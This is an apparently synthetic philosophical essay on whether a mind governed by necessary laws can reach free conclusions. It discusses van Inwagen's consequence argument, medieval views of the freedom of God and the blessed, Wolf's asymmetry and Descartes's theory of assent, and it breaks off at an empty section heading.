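# Can a mind governed by necessary laws reach free conclusions of its own?

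## What it means for a conclusion to be necessary, free and one's own

Philosophers and theologians have disagreed for centuries about whether a mind can reach a conclusion freely when that conclusion is made necessary by logic, by evidence too strong to resist, or by the causes that shaped the mind. A conclusion here is a belief that someone reaches by reasoning from other beliefs or from evidence. The debate takes much of its vocabulary from the more familiar problem of free will, which mostly concerns actions. It also raises the question of in what sense a conclusion belongs to the person who reached it if they could not have reached a different one.

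Suppose a woman looks out of her window in the morning and sees that the street is dry. She knows that if it rained in the night, the street is wet, so she concludes that it did not rain. Most people would agree that she had to conclude this, but "had to" can mean at least three things here, and they are easy to confuse.

Calling a conclusion necessary can mean that it follows logically, so that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Suppose the premises are that rain would have left the street wet and that the street is dry, and the conclusion is that it did not rain last night. The necessity belongs to the whole "if … then". It would be a mistake to call the conclusion itself necessary, since it could have rained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives the general form of this mistake: from "necessarily, if P then Q"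 together with "P", it does not follow that Q is necessary. Logical necessity also does not guarantee that anyone will draw the conclusion. A man might believe both premises and never put them together. Or he might trust a forecast of rain so much that he decides the street must have dried before dawn, and so gives up the first premise. He cannot consistently believe both premises and that it rained, but logic alone does not settle which of these beliefs should go. A law of right reasoning says how one must reason to reason correctly, and people often break such laws, for instance by inferring rain from a wet street when a cleaning lorry has just gone past.

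"Had to" can also describe how things seem to the woman. With the dry street in front of her, she finds that she cannot withhold assent (acceptance of a proposition as true), an experience Descartes emphasised. This felt necessity does not prove that her reasoning is good, since the man who overlooked the lorry may have felt just as unable to doubt that it had rained. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that believing is under voluntary control. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* points out that the dispute over this view is meant to be separate from the dispute over causes, because opponents of voluntarism hold that even if nobody has free will, people can still raise an arm at will in a way in which they can never believe at will.

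Lastly, an event is causally necessary when earlier events and the laws of nature together determine it. Light from the street reached the woman's eyes and her brain changed state, and given everything that had happened before, no other state could have followed. A machine with a camera and a few lines of code could produce the words "no rain" just as inevitably. A faulty machine could do the same on a wet morning, so a mistake can be as causally necessary as a proof.

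### Determinism and the parties to the dispute

Determinism is usually defined as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails a complete description of the world at every other time. Whether it is true depends on what the laws are like, and quantum physics has left the question open. Compatibilism is the view that a determined act or belief can be free, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false. An incompatibilist who thinks that people have free will, and that determinism is therefore false, is a libertarian (in a sense unrelated to politics). An incompatibilist who accepts determinism and rejects free will is a hard determinist. Some philosophers think free will is impossible whatever the laws turn out to be, and the Stanford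 Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as a separate group.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed, 59.2 per cent of those who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned toward compatibilism. Libertarianism drew 18.8 per cent, "no free will" 11.2 per cent, and other answers 11.4 per cent. In *Thinking about Free Will*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen discusses the 2009 survey, in which compatibilism got almost exactly the same share. He suspects that many respondents used the word to mean that *moral responsibility*, rather than free will, is compatible with determinism. By free will he means being able, sometimes, to act otherwise than one does. He also reports a colleague's estimate that most analytical philosophers are compatibilists, while most of those who have worked on free will are not. The survey question was about free will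 in general, so a respondent could be a compatibilist about actions such as signing a contract and have no settled opinion about inferences, such as concluding that it did not rain.

### Two ideas of freedom

The question is difficult partly because people want different things from freedom. Some want freedom from necessity, meaning that nothing fixes in advance what one will choose or conclude. This requires alternative possibilities, the ability to do or conclude something other than what one does. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) thinks that this is the common-sense view, and that people picture a free choice as a fork in the road.

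For others, freedom is submission to truth. A mind is free when what is true or right governs it, rather than fear, wishful thinking or anything else that competes with truth. The nineteenth-century logician George Boole had something like this in mind when he contrasted necessity with the supremacy of truth. Gianfranco Mormino, in a collection on the history of free will in Argumenta (2025), finds a similar view in the German philosopher and mathematician Leibniz, for whom freedom is a perfection that consists in rational activity. Leibniz did insist that free actions could have gone otherwise, but on Mormino's reading this openness explains how people go wrong rather than what makes them free.

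The woman at the window is an example of a thinker who cannot help accepting a sound proof, one with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. She has no alternative, so she is not free if freedom means freedom from necessity. But if freedom means submission to truth, she could hardly be freer, and an ability to look at the dry street and conclude that it rained would be a defect in her.

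Following the first idea, van Inwagen came to believe that a person who sees every reason to do A and no reason to do B is not able to do B. He was writing about actions, but the principle extends fairly easily to the window example, where the woman sees every reason to conclude that it did not rain and none to conclude that it did. Van Inwagen infers that at most a small proportion of people's choices are free, and that these occur only when the reasons leave people in real doubt. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked him for the "lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning that a view with this consequence refutes itself, but van Inwagen did not change his mind.

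An incompatibilist might try to avoid the consequence by saying that the woman does have an alternative. List says something similar about Martin Luther, who supposedly told his judges "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett thought Luther acted freely even without an alternative, because he was the author of his act. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not willing to do. The parallel for belief is awkward, because to conclude that it rained, the woman would have to stop going by the evidence. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* more or less accepts this. It defends a freedom of belief that includes alternative possibilities, partly on the ground that people can deceive themselves. That seems an odd ability to value. Still, an ability can matter to someone who never uses it, and a person who could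 have deceived herself but didn't perhaps deserves some credit.

### The consequence argument for a belief

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is van Inwagen's consequence argument. If determinism is true, what people do is a consequence of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Nobody has any say over those, so nobody has any say over what follows from them. Van Inwagen framed the argument in terms of acts, but the same reasoning applies to the woman's conclusion.

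Let C be the statement that the woman concludes, this morning, that it did not rain. (C is about her and her belief. Nobody supposes that she had a choice about the rain.) Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, and let L be all the laws of nature. The box □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then". Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The argument uses two rules:

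- Alpha: from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about a truth of logic.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, or about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q.

The steps are these:

1. □((H & L) → C). This is what determinism amounts to in the woman's case.
2. □(H → (L → C)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → C)), from 2 by alpha.
4. NH. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
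5. N(L → C), from 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NC, from 5 and 6 by beta.

So nobody, the woman included, ever had a choice about whether she would conclude that it did not rain. This is much stronger than the claim that beliefs are involuntary. Even if she cannot believe at will, she might have stayed in bed and never looked at the street, and then C would have been false. If the argument works, she had no choice about that either. The argument would work equally well if she had misread the street, since C can be any truth. This gives anyone who thinks of freedom as submission to truth a reason to doubt that the argument bears on the freedom that matters in reasoning.

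The argument starts from the premise that nobody has a choice about H or L, and uses beta to conclude that nobody has a choice about what follows from them. It therefore avoids the mistake of inferring "necessarily Q" from "necessarily, if P then Q" and "P". But its validity depends on beta, and Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that van Inwagen's version of beta is invalid. They first proved that alpha and beta together yield a further rule, agglomeration, which allows us to infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) sets out the proof, which uses the logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By alpha, nobody has a choice about that truth, and applying beta twice then gives N(p & q).

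But agglomeration is false. Suppose that someone does not toss a coin but could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q "the coin does not land tails". Both are true because she does not toss the coin. She had no choice about p, because she could not have made the coin land heads, and for the same reason she had no choice about q. Yet she did have a choice about their conjunction, because tossing the coin would have made one of them false. Alpha seems beyond doubt, so beta must be rejected, as van Inwagen conceded.

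His repair was to change the meaning of N. A truth is now "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, had they done it, the truth *might* have been false. The coin is then no counterexample, because someone could have tossed it and it might have landed heads, so p was never untouchable. Hausmann argues that beta, read this way, follows from the standard logic of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would or might have happened if things had gone differently. The word "might" is essential. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, examines the rival reading with "would" and derives a contradiction from the coin case, given a principle that holds in the most popular of these logics. Another repair keeps the meaning of N and tightens the rule: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq. The past and the laws then form a single premise, N(H & L),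 and NC follows in one step. The original rule may not need repair at all. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that it is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, so the coin refutes it only for those who reject a principle of that theory.

The repairs probably make the argument valid, but its premises could still be false, and Hausmann leaves open whether the past and the laws are untouchable. David Lewis had already given compatibilists a reason to deny that they are. Suppose that determinism is true and that the woman was nevertheless able to conclude otherwise. Had she done so, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis thought that the past would have been the same until shortly before, and the laws very slightly different. He distinguished the ability to break a law, which would be miraculous, from the ability to do something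 such that, if one did it, some law would already have been broken. The woman needs only the second ability, but a compatibilist who grants it to her must deny that L is untouchable. An incompatibilist will find that denial incredible. The two sides then disagree about what "able" means, and the formal argument cannot settle that disagreement.

Older compatibilists held that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. This is a poor account of reasoning, because hardly anyone reaches a conclusion by trying to believe it. Matthias Steup has argued that beliefs are free in just the way that compatibilists take actions to be, but *Compatibilism and free belief* objects that this analogy clashes with his claim that a person can believe at will even if an intention to believe something cannot cause the belief. A more promising test is whether a thinker is reasons-responsive,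 meaning that she is disposed to change her act or belief when the reasons for it change. The woman would have concluded that it rained, or at least wondered, if the street had been wet, and this is compatible with determinism. Kokko (2025), in *The Paradox of Freedom*, makes reasons-responsiveness the criterion of free will and adds that indeterminism in a choice takes away some of the agent's control over it. This point is even stronger for conclusions, because it would count against the woman as a reasoner if the same dry street and the same beliefs could have led her to either answer.

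### Three ways of owning a conclusion

A conclusion might be the woman's own because it originates in her. This is ownership as source, and almost no conclusion meets its strict form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that free action requires being the ultimate source of one's choices, and that nobody is an ultimate source if everything they do goes back to circumstances outside their control. Compatibilists reply that chance would not help, because a choice without a sufficient cause is no more under a person's control than a roulette wheel spinning in her brain. In a looser sense, the conclusion need only come from her own reasoning and not, say, from a neighbour's word. The woman at the window meets that standard whether or not determinism is true.

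Under ownership as endorsement, a conclusion is hers if she stands behind it when she reflects on it. The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on desire. As another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person with conflicting desires can form a higher-order volition, through which she identifies with one desire and distances herself from the other. But the conflict can recur at the higher level, and a person may be as divided about her standards of evidence as about the evidence. Ownership as answerability is more public, because it depends on whether others can properly ask for her reasons, as they can for a conclusion but not for a headache. If she concludes that it didn't rain, someone can fairly ask why she thinks so, and she can answer that the street is dry.

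These usually go together, but they need not. Suppose the woman grew up with a father who insisted that the weather service is always wrong. One morning, with the curtains still drawn, she hears on the radio that it rained in the night and finds herself concluding that it did not. She got this habit from her father, thinks it silly when she reflects on it, and would disown it. But if she announces at breakfast that it did not rain, her husband can still ask why she thinks so, and "that's how I was brought up" would not answer his question. She is answerable for a conclusion that she neither originated, in the strict sense, nor endorses. A fever that put the same thought into her head would come from her own body, but nobody would ask her to defend the thought.

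How can she be answerable if she could not have concluded anything else? Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, holds that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were at some point able to act otherwise. That point may come long before the act. A drunk driver who cannot swerve in time could have refused the drink. Beliefs can also depend on earlier choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* gives the example of someone who spends time with relatives of different politics, which may change her views without her intending it. The woman, likewise, could have spent less of her youth listening to her father. If determinism is true and the consequence argument is sound, however, she never had that choice, and on van Inwagen's view she is not responsible for her conclusion. A compatibilist who relies on reasons-responsiveness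 need not look so far back. He would ask how she responds when she opens the curtains and sees that the street is wet.

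## God and the blessed, who cannot go wrong and are called free

The woman at the window could not have concluded that it rained, but she might have made a mistake on a darker morning or after less sleep. Medieval theologians had to think about minds that cannot go wrong at all. They held that neither God nor the blessed (the saints in heaven and the angels who stayed loyal to God) can sin, and that both are free, and freer than anyone on earth. These claims cannot all be true if freedom is the power to choose either good or evil.

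In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine asks whether God lacks freedom because he cannot sin, and plainly expects the answer no. He describes two stages of human freedom. Adam was able not to sin, but he was also able to sin. The blessed will not be able to sin, and Augustine thinks their wills are "more truly free" for it, because sinning no longer attracts them. He compares this with immortality. Adam was able not to die, the blessed will not be able to die, and it would be odd to call theirs a poorer immortality because it leaves out an option. God is unable to sin by nature, whereas the blessed receive this inability as a gift. Augustine thinks the earlier kind of freedom suited people who still had merit to earn, so he may have thought that credit sometimes depends on having had an alternative.

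Augustine was arguing against Pelagius, a British monk who held that people can always either sin or refrain from sinning, because God made this power part of their nature. Boulnois's *What is Freedom?* (2017) describes Augustine's reply. It is up to us not to want misery. On Pelagius's view, we should therefore also be able to want misery, but nobody can. So something can be up to us even though we are incapable of the opposite. On Boulnois's reading, Augustine holds that freedom is directed only toward the good, and that a person who chooses evil suffers a failure of freedom.

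All of this is about the will. Theologians generally denied that God reasons from premises to conclusions, since he knows everything at once. Strictly speaking, then, he assents to truths without concluding them. But the inability to sin has a counterpart in thought, the inability to be mistaken, and we can ask whether what these writers said about the will also applies there.

### Augustine on submitting to truth

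In book II of *On the Free Choice of the Will* (translated 2010), a dialogue with his friend Evodius, Augustine writes: "Our freedom is this: to submit to this truth". He identifies this truth with God, and has already argued by elimination that it is higher than the mind. People judge what is below them, saying that a surface is less square than it ought to be, or that someone understands less than he ought to. But nobody says that seven and three *ought* to make ten. People find that they do, and are pleased to have found it. Truth is therefore not below the mind. It is not the mind's equal either, because minds see more of the truth at one time and less at another, while the truth stays the same.

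Submission normally sounds like a loss of freedom. Augustine has an argument that in this case it is not:

1. The soul enjoys something freely only if it enjoys it securely.
2. Nobody is secure in a good that he can lose against his will.
3. Nobody loses truth against his will.
4. So the insecurity that spoils other enjoyments does not spoil the enjoyment of truth.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Augustine contrasts truth with a beautiful song and with sunlight. A crowd can push me away from the singer, and the sun sets whether I like it or not. Truth has no location, and one person's share of it leaves just as much for everyone else, so nothing outside me can separate me from it. If I part from it, it is because my will has come to delight in lesser things, and nobody wills anything unwillingly.

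This is hard to believe as a claim about knowledge. A blow to the head can make a mathematician forget a theorem, and a good forgery can lead a careful historian to give up a true belief, though neither wanted that to happen. Augustine could reply that the truth remains available to both and that they have only stopped grasping it. But he admits that minds see more of the truth at some times than at others, and people must grasp something to enjoy it. The third step works much better for the blessed, who cannot be injured or deceived.

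Augustine's account also makes it harder to call a conclusion one's own. He insists that truth is not "yours or mine". When two people look at the same colour, each sees it with his own eyes, but the colour is not part of either's eyes. In the same way, when two of the blessed see that seven and three are ten, neither is the source of that truth, and each can call only the seeing her own. So the blessed hardly own their conclusions in the sense of being their source, but they own them in the sense of endorsing them about as fully as anyone could, since they delight in what they see and have no second thoughts about it.

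Some readers nevertheless regard Augustine as a libertarian. Schindler (2002), in *Freedom Beyond Our Choosing*, sets out their evidence, mostly from book III. There Augustine says that nobody can blame a stone for falling, because its nature makes it fall, but that people are to blame for what they do voluntarily. When Evodius asks what causes the will to choose as it does, Augustine answers that any cause he named would need a further cause, so the explanation has to stop at the will. Schindler objects that these passages explain how sin is possible but don't give a general account of freedom. For Augustine, the will naturally tends toward the good. If freedom meant being determined by nothing except one's own choice, people would be free only when they turned against that tendency, and at least one commentator has accepted this result. But it would make the blessed the least free of all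 creatures, so Augustine could hardly have accepted it. He may have believed that people can be free without an open choice, even though they need one to be blamed.

### Anselm's definition

Anselm of Canterbury, writing in the late eleventh century, wanted a single definition of freedom that would fit God, angels and human beings. In *On Free Will*, a teacher and a student work one out. The teacher begins by arguing that "free" should mean the same when we apply it to God and to ourselves, just as "animal" means the same when we apply it to two very different animals. Since God and the good angels are free but cannot sin, he reasons, the ability to sin cannot be part of what "free" means.

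The student objects that a will able either to sin or not to sin seems freer than one that can't sin. The teacher asks him to compare two people who are both as they ought to be, and for whom this state is good. One can lose it and be led into something harmful, while the other cannot. The student agrees that the one who cannot lose it is freer. Adding the ability to sin therefore makes a will less free, and removing it makes the will freer, so Anselm concludes that this ability is neither freedom nor any part of it.

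The student probably gives in too soon. Someone who cannot lose what is good for him is better off, and safer, but anyone who thinks freedom means having options would deny that he is freer. Anselm treats freedom as a perfection from the start. His earlier point about God and the angels doesn't depend on this assumption, but it will persuade only people who already believe that God is free.

Anselm next considers what freedom is for. Adam and the angels had it before any of them sinned, so that they could will what they ought to will, a state he calls rectitude, or uprightness, of will. He concludes by elimination that freedom was given to them for keeping rectitude. They did not need freedom to acquire rectitude, because God had given them rectitude. Nor was freedom meant to help them abandon rectitude, since that would be sinning, or recover it afterwards, since the prospect of recovery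 would have made them careless. They also had to keep rectitude because it was right, not for a reward, or keeping it would not have counted as justice. Anselm therefore defines freedom as the power to keep rectitude of will for the sake of rectitude itself.

People can have a power without being able to use it. A man with good eyes has the power to see a mountain even when there is no mountain nearby, and a sinner who has lost his rectitude still has the power to keep it if God restores it. While a person has rectitude, nobody can take it from him. Anselm says that when a man lies to save his life, the threat does not force him to lie, since he lies because he wants to live more than he wants to be truthful. Not even God could remove rectitude from a will, because a will has rectitude when it wills what God wants it to will. To remove it, God would have to want the person not to will what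 God wants him to will, which is a contradiction.

God and the blessed fit the definition perfectly, since they keep their rectitude and cannot lose it. But God's freedom comes from nobody else, while angels and humans receive theirs from him. So only God owns what he thinks and wills in the strict sense of being its ultimate source. Anselm does not think angels and humans are less free for having received their freedom, though people who worry about minds made truthful by someone else may disagree.

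Anselm deliberately limits the definition to the will, explaining that he included the words "of will" to exclude the rectitude of other things, "such as a stick or an opinion". Yet in the dialogue *On Truth* (in the *Complete Philosophical and Theological Treatises of Anselm of Canterbury*, 2000), he had argued that opinions have a rectitude of their own. On his account, the purpose of a statement is to signify that things are as they are. When it does so, it does what it ought, and its truth consists only in this. Muller (2025) takes this to be Anselm's model for every other kind of rectitude. Anselm immediately extends it to thought, arguing that we have the ability to think that something is or is not so in order to think what is the case, and that whoever thinks what is the case thinks as he ought.

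Mistakes about what we see are failures of this kind. A stick half under water looks broken, and a boy is frightened by a statue of a dragon with its mouth open. Anselm places the fault in the judgement rather than the eyes, which show what they can. The boy sees just what an old man would see. So thinking has a standard that people can fail to meet, much as they can break a law of right reasoning. Anselm also remarks that by thinking something a person signifies that he ought to think it. This comes close to ownership as answerability, because someone who has made that claim can fairly be asked to justify it.

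Having a standard to meet is not enough for freedom, though. Fire cannot fail to heat, and Anselm says that in heating it does what it ought and even "does the truth". Angels cannot fail either, but they know what is right and will it because it is right, while fire neither knows nor wills anything. For the same reason, Anselm denies that a falling stone is just. He also denies that a man who feeds the hungry to show off is just, because the man wills the right thing for the wrong reason.

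Anselm's definition of freedom can easily be adapted to belief, but without his guarantee that nobody can take rectitude away. Freedom of judgement would be the power to keep to the truth because it is the truth. A pupil who accepts the right answer only to please his teacher would then resemble the man who feeds the hungry to show off. Anselm derives the guarantee from the fact that a person cannot will something against his will, but people often come to believe things against their will. A wife who finds a letter in her husband's coat may be unable to go on trusting him, even if the letter is a forgery.

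### Bernard's three freedoms

The Cistercian abbot Bernard of Clairvaux divided freedom into three kinds in *Concerning Grace and Free Will* (written shortly before 1128, translated 1920). This let him say that the blessed have more of two kinds than we do and exactly as much of the third.

| Freedom from | Bernard's other name for it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| necessity | free choice | God and all rational creatures equally, including the devil |
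| sin | free counsel | God and the blessed completely, some righteous people in part |
| misery | free pleasure | God and the blessed completely, people rapt in contemplation for rare moments |

Bernard says the first kind, freedom from necessity, can never be lost, because it lies in consent. To lose it, a person would have to will nothing at all or will something unwillingly, and Bernard thinks neither is possible. A person whose will changes is still willing something. The devil therefore persists in evil as freely as the angels persist in good. Some people complain that they want to have a good will and can't. Bernard answers that they lack freedom from sin but still have freedom from necessity, because wanting a better will is already an act of will.

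Bernard writes that God and the angels remain good "of their own will, and not of any extrinsic necessity". The necessity he rules out is compulsion from outside, which would produce an act without the agent's consent. It does not matter to Bernard that God is certain to remain good, or that God could not do otherwise. So far this sounds like compatibilism, since a creature could have such freedom without alternative possibilities.

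Elsewhere Bernard sounds quite different. He says that reason accompanies the will everywhere, but only to instruct it. If reason imposed such a necessity on the will that it could not consent to wrong, or could not follow grace into doing right, the will would no longer be a will. Passages like this encourage a libertarian reading. On that reading, free choice belongs to our nature as persons, and God wants us to be happy forever as persons. He therefore cannot save us unless we freely choose it, and our relation to him cannot be deterministic. Bernard does say that salvation needs the consent of the person saved.

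This seems a reasonable account of human beings on earth. It fits heaven less well, because nobody there can consent to evil, yet Bernard calls their freedom from necessity complete. A libertarian could say that the saints earned their state through earlier open choices, just as van Inwagen's drunk driver lost control of the car through an earlier choice to drink. But God could never have sinned, so the libertarian would have to find God's open choices elsewhere, perhaps among different goods.

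Bernard says memory and thought are subject to necessity, except in so far as the will governs them. The woman at the window was free to go and look, but the conclusion she reached after looking would not count as free. He adds that a slow intellect condemns no one and a quick one makes no one innocent. Aquinas and Duns Scotus later gave much closer attention to when evidence compels assent.

### Two students and a proof

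The American philosopher Susan Wolf would agree with Bernard about slow intellects, but not about quick ones. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), she argues, without relying on theology, that people who do the right thing for the right reasons are free in the sense that moral responsibility requires, even if they are determined. People who do the wrong thing are free only if they could have done otherwise. She points out that we are praising someone when we say he couldn't hurt a fly. Ten years later she developed this into her Reason View, on which freedom is the ability to act in accordance with the true and the good.

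Suppose two students, Ruth and Tom, are reading Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply the primes on any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. It must have a prime factor, so some prime is missing from the list. Ruth sees this at once and can't help accepting it. Tom tries just as hard but can't see why adding one matters. Since primes get rarer as numbers get bigger, he concludes that they eventually run out. Neither student could have reached a different conclusion.

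If freedom is the absence of necessity, Ruth and Tom are equally unfree, but on the Reason View Ruth is free and Tom is not. Wolf gets this result by applying a single condition to both success and failure. A student is free if she is able to see what is true for the reasons that show it to be true. Ruth does see it for those reasons, so she must be able to, whether or not she could also have missed it. A student who fails to see it had that ability only if she could have done otherwise.

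A third student, Clare, could easily have followed the proof, but she skimmed it while watching television and reached the same wrong answer as Tom. She was free and is to blame. If Tom had copied the right answer from Ruth, he would have been right but no freer than before. God and the blessed are like Ruth, but about everything rather than just this proof.

An incompatibilist will say that Ruth is merely lucky, since she did not make herself quick at mathematics any more than Tom made himself slow. Wolf, in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), accepts that nobody creates her own mind, and considers the wish to form one's desires from nothing both futile and arbitrary. She says that some forces beyond our control are "friends to freedom", because they give us the faculties with which we recognise reasons. *Freedom and Reason*, a discussion of her work, reports that she wonders why anyone would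 want even to be capable of acting for reasons other than goodness and truth, a question Anselm's teacher might have asked. One could reply to her, as to Anselm, that perhaps nobody wants that, but then she has described a good mind without telling us what a free one is like.

Reasoning responsibly is also different from being responsible for the conclusion one reaches. Tom reasoned responsibly, because he tried his best. The conclusion is still his, and Ruth can ask him why he thinks the primes run out. He would have an answer, though a bad one. So he can be answerable for his conclusion even if Wolf is right that he was not free in reaching it.

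Another difficulty is that the Reason View depends on there being a right answer. The blog post *Wolfs Asymmetrical Freedom Conditional* (2021) counts this dependence as a major contribution of Wolf's, arguing that philosophers of action cannot debate freedom without assuming some moral theory. If two people disagree about whether an act was wrong, they may also have to disagree about whether the agent was free. The view is probably easier to defend for proofs than for morals, since nobody disputes Euclid's theorem.

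In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a long review of Wolf's book, Fischer and Ravizza attack the asymmetry. They agree with Wolf that praise does not require an alternative, but they think blame does not require one either. They use a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt invented in 1969, in which someone is ready to prevent an agent from changing course but never has to. Suppose a prankster has secretly fitted Clare with a device that would distract her if she began to concentrate on the proof. She never begins, so the device stays off. With the device in place, she could not have reached the right conclusion, but she still seems to be at fault because she went wrong through laziness. If that is right, neither Ruth nor Clare needed an alternative.

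Wolf can reply that Clare has the competence to follow the proof and nothing actually interfered with it, while Tom lacks the competence, so no device is needed to explain his failure. If "ability" means competence of this sort, Clare is to blame, Tom is not, and Ruth deserves credit. Wolf would also no longer need her 1980 claim that a person who goes wrong is free only if she was not determined, because Clare might have had the competence and been determined not to use it.

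But Wolf would have to give up the claim that blame requires being able to do otherwise, in the sense that the consequence argument is about. She would require the same thing of all three students, that they be competent to recognise the reasons, and this is close to the reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza themselves favour. She could still hold that Ruth is free although she cannot go wrong, and that Tom is not free because he cannot go right.

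### Logic and love

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Frankfurt also compares being moved by logic with being moved by love. Ruth cannot help accepting the theorem, and a father who loves his daughter cannot help caring whether she is ill. Frankfurt observes that such people usually feel liberated, and even enlarged, rather than helpless. He suggests that this is because the proof or the person draws their attention away from themselves, so that what they do depends on that object and not on their own passing wishes.

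An addict may also be unable to resist, but he may wish his craving would go away. The father does not wish he could stop caring about his daughter, and would be horrified if someone offered him a pill that would make him stop. He endorses his inability, and in this he resembles Augustine's blessed, who cannot sin and take "unfailing delight" in not sinning.

Augustine and Wolf think that necessity leaves a mind free when what governs it is true or good, but for Frankfurt, love does not depend on the worth of its object, and a man can love a worthless cause wholeheartedly. Nor does feeling liberated show that a conclusion is true. Tom might have worked all night on a fallacious proof that there are finitely many primes, and felt as exhilarated when he finished as Ruth did when she understood Euclid. He would endorse his conclusion wholeheartedly, but on Wolf's view he would not be free.

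## Descartes's thinker, who cannot doubt what he clearly sees

Bernard held that thinking is subject to necessity except to the extent that the will governs it, but he did not say how far the will's control extends. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas took up that question in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, q. 17, a. 6), where he asks whether people can command their own acts of reason. He thinks they can always set reason to work, as a pupil does by deciding to pay attention. They cannot command it to grasp a truth, because a person either sees the point or doesn't. Whether they can command assent depends on the proposition. Anyone who understands that a whole is greater than its part assents by nature and cannot do otherwise. But many propositions do not convince the intellect so completely, and a person can accept them, reject them or suspend judgement.

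Elsewhere Aquinas says that the intellect also assents necessarily to a conclusion once it sees that the conclusion follows from self-evident principles. So Ruth, the student who saw at once that Euclid's proof works, could choose whether to open the book but not whether to assent to the proof.

John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, distinguished between the mind's powers rather than between kinds of proposition. Some powers act by nature, as fire heats whatever is near it, and others determine themselves. Scotus put the intellect in the first group. When the terms of a proposition make its truth plain, the intellect cannot withhold assent. Only the will can either act or not act in the same circumstances. It can turn the intellect toward one subject and away from another, so we can blame people for neglecting to think about something.

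Cottingham points out in *Cartesian Autonomy* that Aquinas thought freedom of the will excludes coercion but not the necessity of natural inclination, which is why the saints can be free even though they can no longer will evil. Descartes said something similar about belief, and he could do so because he attributed assent to the will rather than the intellect.

### The Fourth Meditation

In the Fourth Meditation (1641), Descartes tries to show that God is not to blame for our mistakes. On his theory of judgement, the intellect only presents ideas, and the will affirms them, denies them or suspends judgement. (Spinoza later denied that the will is a separate faculty.) Both faculties are good of their kind, but we make errors when we use the will to judge matters that the intellect does not perceive clearly and distinctly, meaning with full attention and without confusing them with anything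 else. Descartes says we can and should suspend judgement in such cases. When we do perceive something clearly and distinctly, he holds, we cannot help assenting to it, and we are never wrong.

This resembles Wolf's asymmetry, more than three centuries early, because only the person who goes wrong must have had an alternative.

Descartes gives two descriptions of freedom in a single sentence. He says the will consists simply in our ability to do or not do something, "or rather" in our being moved toward what the intellect presents without feeling that any external force determines us. The first description sounds like a power to go either way, while the second requires no alternative. Descartes immediately adds that he need not be able to go both ways to be free. The more he inclines in one direction because he sees that it is true or good, the more freely he chooses it.

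Commentators disagree about what Descartes means by "or rather". Jayasekera, in *Descartes on Human Freedom*, reports four readings: he is withdrawing the first description, he is clarifying or adding to it, he thinks the two are equivalent, or he thinks freedom sometimes consists in one and sometimes in the other. Anthony Kenny holds the last of these, and thinks that only the second description is essential to freedom. Cottingham broadly agrees, and explains the odd wording by its context. In his view, Descartes has just said that the human will is like God's, as Anselm had, and so thinks first of unlimited power. He then corrects himself and describes a will that moves in perfect harmony with the intellect. Descartes accepted the traditional view that in God, understanding and willing are a single act. A person who sees that two and three make five and assents without hesitation comes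 as close to this as a human being can.

Descartes's main example is his discovery that he exists. While asking whether anything exists, he noticed that he must exist, because he was asking the question. He says that he could not help judging this to be true, because "a great light in the intellect" produced a great inclination in his will, and not because any external force compelled him. He adds that he believed it all the more freely because he was less indifferent. A will is indifferent, in his sense, when no reason pushes it one way rather than another. An example is a man who guesses whether the number of stars is odd or even, with no idea which it is. Descartes calls this indifference the lowest grade of freedom, although many people would regard such a guess as a model of free choice.

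Descartes also imagines two ways God could have kept him from ever making a mistake. God could have given him a clear perception of everything he would ever have to think about, or fixed firmly in his memory the rule never to judge without clear perception. Descartes says he would have lost no freedom either way. In both cases God would work through what Descartes understands or remembers, rather than planting particular judgements in him.

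Most of this reads like compatibilism, but Jayasekera shows that the text leaves some room for an incompatibilist reading. Descartes writes that the inclination followed the light, not that the light caused or necessitated it. And if we are right to feel that no external force determines us, perhaps freedom requires that nothing outside us, including God, does. But "I could not but judge" is hard to read as anything except a statement of necessity. As with the woman at the window, his discovery is free under one idea of freedom and not under the other.

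The thinker's likeness to God has a limit. Descartes believed that God freely created even the truths of mathematics. In a letter of 2 May 1644 to the Jesuit Denis Mesland, he defends the view that God could have made it false that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. God willed some truths to be necessary, but he did not will this necessarily. So God does not submit to truth, because there is no truth until he wills it. Augustine, who identified truth with God, would have found this strange. For Descartes, a human mathematician finds the truths already there, and is most free when she has no choice but to accept them.

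### Praise, automata and the letters to Mesland

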